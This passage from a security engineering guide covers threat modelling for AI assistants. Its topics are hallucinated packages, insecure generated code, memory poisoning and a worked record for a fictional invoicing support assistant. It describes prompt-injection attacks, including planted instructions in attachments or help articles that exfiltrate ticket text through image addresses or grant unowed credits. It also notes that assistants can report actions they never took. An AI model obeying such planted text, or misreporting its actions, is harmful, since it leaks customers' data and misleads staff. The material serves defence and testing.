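| Fine-tune on examples without invented names | Spracklen and colleagues | One model's rate fell from 16.1% to 2.7%, but its score on a coding test fell from 51.4% to 25.3% |
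| Detect suspicious names, then retry or switch models | *Names Can Hurt* | 76% of 300 prompts led to working code without invented names |
| Allow only names on a list | Liu and colleagues | The rate fell to zero on all five models, and each response took at most 0.3 seconds longer |

Prompt injection makes the problem worse because the attacker can name the package. When Djire and colleagues put made-up names in the prompts, the rates rose by up to 45 percentage points. Only the list gives a guarantee, and that guarantee depends on what the list contains. If the list is a copy of PyPI, the attacker's package will be on it after the next update.

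A package's age is another clue. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) counts a package as invented if it was first registered after the model's knowledge cutoff, because the model can't have learned about it. A team could hold any package that new for review, although this check would miss one that an attacker registered years ago.

The chart feature probably needs only a dozen packages, so the team can avoid the problem by installing reviewed versions in the sandbox beforehand and leaving out the installer. A list that short is easy to maintain. Spracklen and colleagues consider curated lists a blunt approach that needs constant updating, which is a fair objection for a general coding assistant.

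### Insecure generated code

A script that uses only reviewed packages can still be insecure. Veracode (2025), which sells code-security tools, gave 80 tasks to more than 100 models and found vulnerabilities in 45% of cases. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reported an average failure rate of 44%, with GPT-5.5 the lowest at 32%.

According to Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), each task is to write a function that a programmer could write securely or insecurely, and Veracode checks the result with its own scanner. The prompts don't include a request for secure code, and the models work without tools or human review.

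In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) used a more demanding test, running the finished programs and attacking them. They took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the surrounding code and had six coding agents rewrite it from a description that didn't mention security. The agents' code worked in 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks, but even the best agent, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure in only 25.1% of them.

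Every task contained a known trap, and the researchers preferred difficult tasks, so the result doesn't mean that three-quarters of all generated code is insecure. The agents did worst when security depended on an unstated policy, such as who may see a certain record. A design record can supply that policy, but this may not be enough. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which most working solutions were insecure even when the request contained hints about the vulnerability.

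Kadam also compared 66 techniques for improving generated code with the simpler method of generating several versions and keeping the one that a code analyser ranks highest. On the one open model he used, only one technique clearly beat this method on the technique's main goal, about as many as chance would produce. The security techniques reduced scanner warnings far more often than they increased the share of code that was both working and secure, so a clean scan is weak evidence that code is both.

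For the chart feature, the team should assume the script is hostile. The sandbox can give it a copy of the sales figures, but no access keys or network connection. The same results apply to features that never run generated code, because a coding agent may have written their permission filter or refund check. Such code can pass every ordinary test and still let through a request crafted to bypass it.

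### Stored output that returns to a context

In October 2025, someone added 47 model-written instruction files for coding agents to a public repository. At least two told agents to run react-codeshift, an npm package that didn't exist. The name seems to combine those of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* reports that the command appeared in 237 repositories, mostly because people had copied the original repository. In January 2026, Eriksen registered the name with an empty package before an attacker could, and the package then got one to four downloads a day. He attributes these to agents following the files, though download counts don't show what made the downloads.

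That mistake spread without an attacker. The web shop's case summaries could spread a planted instruction in the same way.

An attacker may also be able to write to an assistant's memory without going through the model. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a scenario in which a malicious web page makes a logged-in user's browser send the memory service a request to store a false payment address. The assistant retrieves this address when the user later asks where to send money. To prevent this, the service can require a secret token that other websites don't have, and ask the user before saving payment details. The researchers also recommend recording where each memory came from and keeping user-approved memories separate from the rest.

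Origin labels let the shop's code keep planted text out of other customers' contexts. But the text can still reappear in the original customer's context on later visits, so stored output also needs an expiry date, after which the search no longer finds it.

The expiry date has to pass from the sources to anything the model derives from them:

expiry(summary) = earliest of expiry(d₁), expiry(d₂), …, expiry(dₙ)

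Suppose tickets expire after 30 days and an attacker opens one containing a planted line on 1 March. If the assistant summarises the ticket on 25 March and the summary gets a new 30-day limit, the line stays in the search until 24 April, and another summary could extend it again. If the summary inherits the ticket's expiry date, both the ticket and the summary drop out of the search on 31 March.

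There is little published evidence on how long to keep stored text, and a short limit removes history that the assistant could use. The shop can preserve some of that history by storing the main facts in fixed fields. A record such as "Order 4471, blender, leaking, refunded £39" cannot contain an instruction if the numbers come from the order system and the fault comes from a fixed list. The shop can keep those fields searchable for years and let only the free text expire.

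## A completed record and the tests drawn from it

The record below is for an invented feature, and all its names and figures are fictional. A company sells invoicing software to 400 businesses, which open about 20,000 support tickets a day. Its support assistant reads each ticket and any attachments, retrieves help articles and the customer's own past tickets, and drafts a reply for a staff member to send. It can also grant credits, which reduce the customer's next bill.

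### The record

| Entry | What the team wrote |
|---|---|
| Purpose and owner | Drafts replies to support tickets. Owner: Karen Holt, support engineering. Assumptions: only logged-in users open tickets, and everyone with a login may read all of their own company's tickets |
| Assets | Customers' tickets and attachments, the credit budget, correct advice about invoices, the prompt log |
| Forbidden actions | Showing one customer another's data. Crediting any account except the one that opened the ticket. Sending a reply that no member of staff has read |
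| Data flow diagram | Ticket form → ticket store → assistant → policy service → search or billing → staff screen → customer. Trust boundaries: the ticket form, each customer's tickets, the billing service. Outside party: the model provider. The sales team's import tool also writes to the ticket store |
| Inference surface | In: system prompt, tickets, attachments and their file names, help articles, past tickets, tool results. Out: drafts, tool calls, prompt log. Fixed model version. A typical ticket costs $0.12, with limits of $0.40 a ticket and $4,000 a day |
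| Isolation boundary | The search service returns help articles and tickets whose customer ID matches the login, and nothing else |
| Action allow-list | Search help articles. Search this customer's tickets. Grant one credit per ticket, of at most $50, to the account that opened it, with at most five a week per customer and 200 a day in total |
| Output sinks | Staff screen, email to the customer, billing service, weekly spreadsheet of ticket summaries |

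The second assumption is the most likely to fail. A customer might give logins to both its finance director and a temporary clerk, and the clerk could then read the director's tickets through the assistant.

| Threat | Statement |
|---|---|
| T1 | A user who can open a ticket can get the assistant to retrieve other companies' tickets, which leads to a reply containing their data, harming those companies' confidentiality |
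| T2 | A stranger who gets a customer to attach a file can plant an instruction that puts ticket text into an image address, which leads to a staff browser sending that text to the stranger, harming the customer's confidentiality |
| T3 | A customer, or anyone who can edit a help article, can plant an instruction to grant credits, which leads to credits that nobody is owed, reducing the company's revenue |
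| T4 | A customer who asks about an unusual tax setting can receive a confident wrong answer that staff fail to correct, which leads to wrong invoices, harming the customer's accounts |

| No. | Mitigation | Threats | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | The search service filters by customer before searching, and refuses if the customer ID is missing | T1 | Prevents |
| M2 | A nightly job compares the owner of every logged passage with the owner of the ticket | T1 | Detects |
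| M3 | The staff screen and customer emails show drafts as plain text, with links only to the help centre | T2 | Prevents |
| M4 | The staff browser blocks unlisted hosts and reports each block | T2 | Both |
| M5 | The billing service enforces the credit limits from its own records | T3 | Prevents |
| M6 | The duty manager gets an alert after 100 credits in a day | T3 | Detects |
| M7 | Staff see the relevant help article beside each draft | T4 | Prevents |
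| M8 | A specialist checks 200 sent replies a week | T4 | Detects |
| M9 | Credits and ticket searches fail closed if the policy service gives no decision | T1, T3 | Prevents |

| Entry | What the team wrote |
|---|---|
| Logging | The full context, each passage's source and owner, and every proposed call and decision, for 90 days. Two security engineers can read the log. The duty manager gets alerts, including at weekends |
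| Residual risk | A customer who lies convincingly can gain $250 a week. A planted instruction in a help article can cost $10,000 a day until someone stops it. Staff will send some wrong answers. Paul Reiner, head of support, accepted these risks on 2 November 2026 for six months |
| Tests | Cross-tenant probes, decoys, forbidden calls, hostile output and a policy-service outage |
| Review triggers | A new tool, source, sink, model version or permission |

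### How often and how much

If something goes wrong by chance in 1 of 100,000 tickets, the expected number of failures is

20,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.2 a day

or one about every five days and 73 a year. A trial could easily miss it. Even if the company ran the assistant on every ticket for a week, the chance of seeing no failure would be (1 − 1/100,000)^140,000, or about 25%.

The record has to give the unit of each rate. If the assistant makes four model calls per ticket, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 means an average of one failure every five days if the rate is per ticket, but one every 30 hours if it is per call.

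For credits, the team can calculate a maximum loss without estimating how likely an attack is:

maximum loss = $50 × 200 credits × number of days = $10,000 a day

The number of days is easy to underestimate. An attack that starts on a Saturday can use up three daily limits by Monday morning, because Monday's limit becomes available at midnight. That would cost $30,000, so someone has to receive the alerts at weekends.

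Each customer can get at most five credits a week, so it would take at least 40 dishonest customers to use up the daily limit of 200. A single instruction in a help article could also use it up, because the assistant may retrieve the same article for hundreds of customers. For this threat, the team should therefore worry more about who can edit help articles than about who can open tickets.

T1 has no such maximum. One leaked ticket containing a price list could cost a customer more than a month of false credits would cost the company.

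### Turning entries into tests

Most of the tests don't need the real model. As in *Bounded Agents*, the team can assume an attacker already controls it and replace it with a short program that always makes the worst tool call or writes the worst output. The results are then the same every time, apart from ordinary software faults.

| Test | What the team does | The test passes if |
|---|---|---|
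| Cross-tenant probes | Asks 300 questions as one customer about another's tickets, some with injected commands | No passage from another customer enters the context |
| Marked decoys | Stores fake tickets with made-up phrases under dummy customers | No phrase reaches another customer's context, and the nightly job raises an alert when a tester puts one there |
| Forbidden tool calls | Requests a $50.01 credit, a credit to another account, a second credit on one ticket, the 201st of the day, a credit with no amount, and an unlisted tool | The billing records don't change |
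| Output aimed at each sink | Sends an outside image to the staff screen, HTML to the email, a formula to the spreadsheet, and words in the amount field to billing | Nothing loads or runs, and billing rejects the request |
| Policy service off | Stops the service, then makes it slow, then makes it return nonsense | Credits and ticket searches stop, help articles still work, and an alert arrives |

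The decoys belong to dummy customers so that no real customer finds a fake ticket in its own history. They can stay in the live system permanently, because a made-up phrase such as "the Heronby rounding fault" would appear in a real customer's context only if a decoy had leaked into it. The forbidden calls should include two simultaneous requests for the last credit of the day, to test whether both get past the limit.

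The third column refers to contexts and records because an assistant's answer is poor evidence of what happened. An assistant that writes "I have credited $500" may not have credited anything. *GreyZone* (2026), a study of automated attack-testing services, points out that a reply can appear to comply when no action took place, and that real effects may not appear in the reply.

Automatic scoring of answers adds its own errors. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a test program that reported many successful attacks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. It estimates that the simple pattern-matching scorers in most such programs detect about 90% of real successes but flag about 30% of harmless answers. If three of 300 probes really succeeded, such a scorer would flag about three real successes and 89 false ones. Comparing customer IDs in the log avoids this problem.

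### What 300 clean probes prove

Suppose all 300 cross-tenant probes come back clean. If the true leak rate is p and the probes are independent, the chance of n clean probes in a row is (1 − p)^n. By convention, testers look for the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Medical researchers use the same calculation when no patient in a small trial has a particular side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact solution, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 300 probes this is 0.99%, so the approximation is good enough.

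A clean run of 300 is still compatible with a leak rate of 1%. If ordinary tickets leaked at that rate, the assistant would leak on 200 tickets a day.

| Clean probes | Rate they leave open | Tickets a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 2,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.2, or one every five days |

At $0.12 each, the probes in the last row would cost $36,000, and the team would have to repeat them for every new model version. The same arithmetic applies to the specialist who checks 200 replies a week. If the specialist finds no errors in one week, the error rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 300 wrong replies a day. It would take 15 such weeks to lower that upper limit to 20 a day.

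The calculation assumes that the test detects every leak. If it detects only a fraction s of them, the bound becomes 3/(s × n). For example, a search for an exact decoy phrase in the answers might miss half the leaks because the model rewords them. In that case, 300 probes with no detected leaks would still be consistent with a leak rate as high as 2%.

The probes also have to differ. If the team wrote ten questions and ran each 30 times, the evidence could be almost as weak as that from ten probes, which cannot rule out a rate of about 26%.

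An attacker can also keep trying. At a success rate of 1%, 100 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. For attacks with several steps, the outcome also depends on what the attacker loses after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a four-step task in which testers try each step ten times and see only failures. With 97.5% confidence, this result supports a claim that the overall risk is at most 1% for up to 169 attempts if every failure sends the attacker back to the first step, but for only 10 attempts if the attacker keeps the steps already completed.

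Text planted in a stored ticket can give an attacker this advantage, because it remains there after a failed attempt. The calculation also assumes that each step is no easier in the live system than in the tests. More clean tests of the same kind can't confirm this assumption.

### Why a boundary needs a rule as well as a test

If only a line in the system prompt separated the 400 customers, 300 probes could miss the assistant's occasional failures. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* estimates that with a small open model, an instruction in the prompt reduced an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts only from 99.8% to 99.5%, though current commercial models resist attacks far better.

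A filter in the search service fails differently. If a developer forgets to connect it, nearly every probe will leak, as 98% to 100% did without a permission check in the Red Hat experiment, so five probes would almost certainly reveal the mistake. The 300 probes are therefore much better evidence when a rule is in place, because they only have to show that the rule is working, not measure how often a model disobeys.

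Some faults lie between these two cases. The sales team's import tool might give one customer's old tickets the wrong customer ID, so that the filter works for 399 customers and fails for one. If each of the 300 probes targets a customer at random, the chance of never testing that customer is (399/400)^300, or 47%. Using 400 probes, one per customer, would test everyone, but a single probe may still miss a few mislabelled tickets among thousands, so the import tool should check the IDs as well. The nightly job can't catch this fault because it relies on the same wrong labels.

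### Keeping the record up to date

Each review trigger should lead to particular entries and tests, so that a small change doesn't require a complete review.

| Change | Example | Entries to revise | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tool | The assistant may extend payment deadlines | Forbidden actions, allow-list, threats | Forbidden calls, policy service off |
| New source | Transcripts of phone calls | Inference surface, isolation boundary | Cross-tenant probes, decoys |
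| New sink | Replies also appear in a chat app | Output sinks, threats | Hostile output |
| New model version | The provider retires the old one | Inference surface, residual risk | Every test that uses the real model |
| New permission | Credits of up to $100 | Allow-list, residual risk | Forbidden calls |

The last change alters a single number in a settings file, but it doubles the maximum loss from the $10,000 a day that Reiner accepted to $20,000.

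ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) supports most of these triggers. It requires organisations to use threat modelling to address the risks of any new or updated setting. It also recommends treating a major update as a new model, with new security tests, and logging changes to system prompts. Trail of Bits' *Continuous TRAIL* (2025), a security company's guide to maintaining threat models, adds an easily forgotten trigger, a new kind of user. If the company gave its customers' outside accountants a login, the second assumption in the record would probably be false, even if the ticket form and the tools stayed the same.

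A tool can also change without looking any different to the model. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found mismatches between tools' descriptions and their code in 10% to 13% of cases. In its example, a weather tool returns the promised forecast but also sends a file of passwords to an outside server. The trigger for tools should therefore cover changes to their code, even if the name and description stay the same.

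Someone still has to notice that a trigger applies. GitLab's *Threat Modeling HowTo* describes how one company organises this. GitLab makes a platform for storing and reviewing code, and it handles a threat model much like a code change:

1. The feature's author describes the feature to an AI agent, which asks questions and drafts a data flow diagram, a table of threats and a classification of the data. The author confirms each threat.
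2. The agent saves the document as a draft merge request, which is a proposed change that others can review and comment on.
3. The author and the feature team compare the draft with how the feature really works, delete false threats and add missing ones.
4. The application security team reviews the finished version.
5. Each threat gets an issue (a ticket for the developers) with a named assignee and a due date. GitLab also suggests a table that links each threat to its issue or test.
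6. The team updates the document when the feature changes, when people use it in a new setting, or when a review finds gaps.

The agent also scores documents against a 22-point checklist. GitLab's *Application Security Review Process* adds labels for "needed" and "done", so the company can track which features have a threat model.

This process provides several things that developers in the study by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues wanted, including clear ownership and links to tickets. The project manager first receives each threat's issue and can reassign it, so the threat doesn't sit in a document that nobody has to act on.

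GitLab keeps its threat models in a separate repository, which makes them easy to find and compare. But a developer can then change a feature's code without opening its threat model. Trail of Bits suggests keeping the threat model beside the code as one option. It also recommends that a responsible person document how a significant change affects security before anyone merges it.

Software could enforce part of this for the support assistant. The tool list, source list, system prompt and model version are in files, so the company's code platform can block any change to those files until someone updates the record or Holt confirms that it needs no update. Giving another person permission to edit help articles wouldn't trigger the check, because that permission is in another system. Holt should compare the list of editors with the record once a month.

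### Machine-drafted threat models

GitLab recommends its agent as the first step for every new threat model, but calls the agent's output "never final". It also warns that smaller models cover threats noticeably less well. The handbook gives no figures for how many threats the agent misses, and published evaluations of similar tools vary widely in what they measure.

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that drafts a threat model from a picture of the design. Three image-reading models each list threats, and a fourth model combines the lists. The researchers trained the image-reading models on about 1,200 computer-generated diagrams. Before this training, one model found only prompt injection in an example diagram. Afterwards, it also found poisoned context and unsafe tool calls.

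The paper calls the system accurate but presents only training curves and examples. It gives no count of the threats the system found, missed or invented compared with a human expert. The curves also show signs of overfitting, where a model learns its training examples better than the general task. The evaluation doesn't show whether the system would find T1 in the record above.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, report a result that looks more impressive, a fall in attack success from 80% to 15%. In their method, a person rather than a machine drafts the analysis, using a web tool that provides checklists and calculates risk scores. They applied it to a test chatbot that read customers' emails and used Llama-3-8b, a small open model. They ran 50 attack prompts three times each, then removed markup from retrieved documents, put markers around the emails and tested again.

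The fall shows that these two defences helped against those attacks. It is little evidence for the threat-modelling method, because there was no comparison with a team that used another method or none. The attacks also don't seem to have been adapted to the defences. If each attempt had an independent 15% chance of success, ten attempts would bring the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once back to 80%.

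The paper's most dramatic example shows the chatbot apparently making a customer an administrator and printing a table of passwords. The paper mentions no tool that could do either, so the model may have made up the text. That would still be a failure, but a much less serious one than a real leak.

A better evaluation gives the tool a system with known flaws. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) did this in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* with ThreMoLIA, their own tool, which used GPT-5. They gave it diagrams and descriptions of two applications that other developers had made insecure on purpose. On an imitation bank with 63 known vulnerabilities, two ThreMoLIA runs combined covered 58, while Microsoft's older rule-based tool covered 35. ThreMoLIA covered all ten of the vulnerabilities in the bank's AI customer support, and Microsoft's tool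 covered none of them.

This is encouraging for a feature like the support assistant, but the score doesn't penalize false threats, so a tool could raise it by listing as many threats as possible. The applications are public, and GPT-5's training data may have included them, although the researchers changed the applications' names. Teaching applications also tend to have textbook flaws.

An earlier comparison with people was much less favourable to the tools. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with the work of novices and experts on two systems that identify people by physical features such as face or fingerprint. The tools performed poorly, especially at finding the threats that experts found. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but the two studies also set different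 tasks. A tool can identify textbook flaws and still miss one that depends on how a particular business works, such as a flaw involving the sales team's import tool.

Human review is supposed to correct these drafts, but it may be less reliable than GitLab assumes. In the pilot for *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), 41 people judged whether proposed threats were real. Those who had advice from a language model accepted more false threats, and all of them used the first advice it gave. About half the participants were new to secure design, so an experienced security team would probably do better. But a feature's author, who does the first review at GitLab, may have no more security experience than the participants did.

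The company could reduce this problem by having the team write its own short list of threats before anyone sees the machine's draft. It could also test the drafting tool on an old feature with known flaws, using only documents that existed before anyone found the flaws. The team should count the flaws the tool misses and the false threats someone has to delete.
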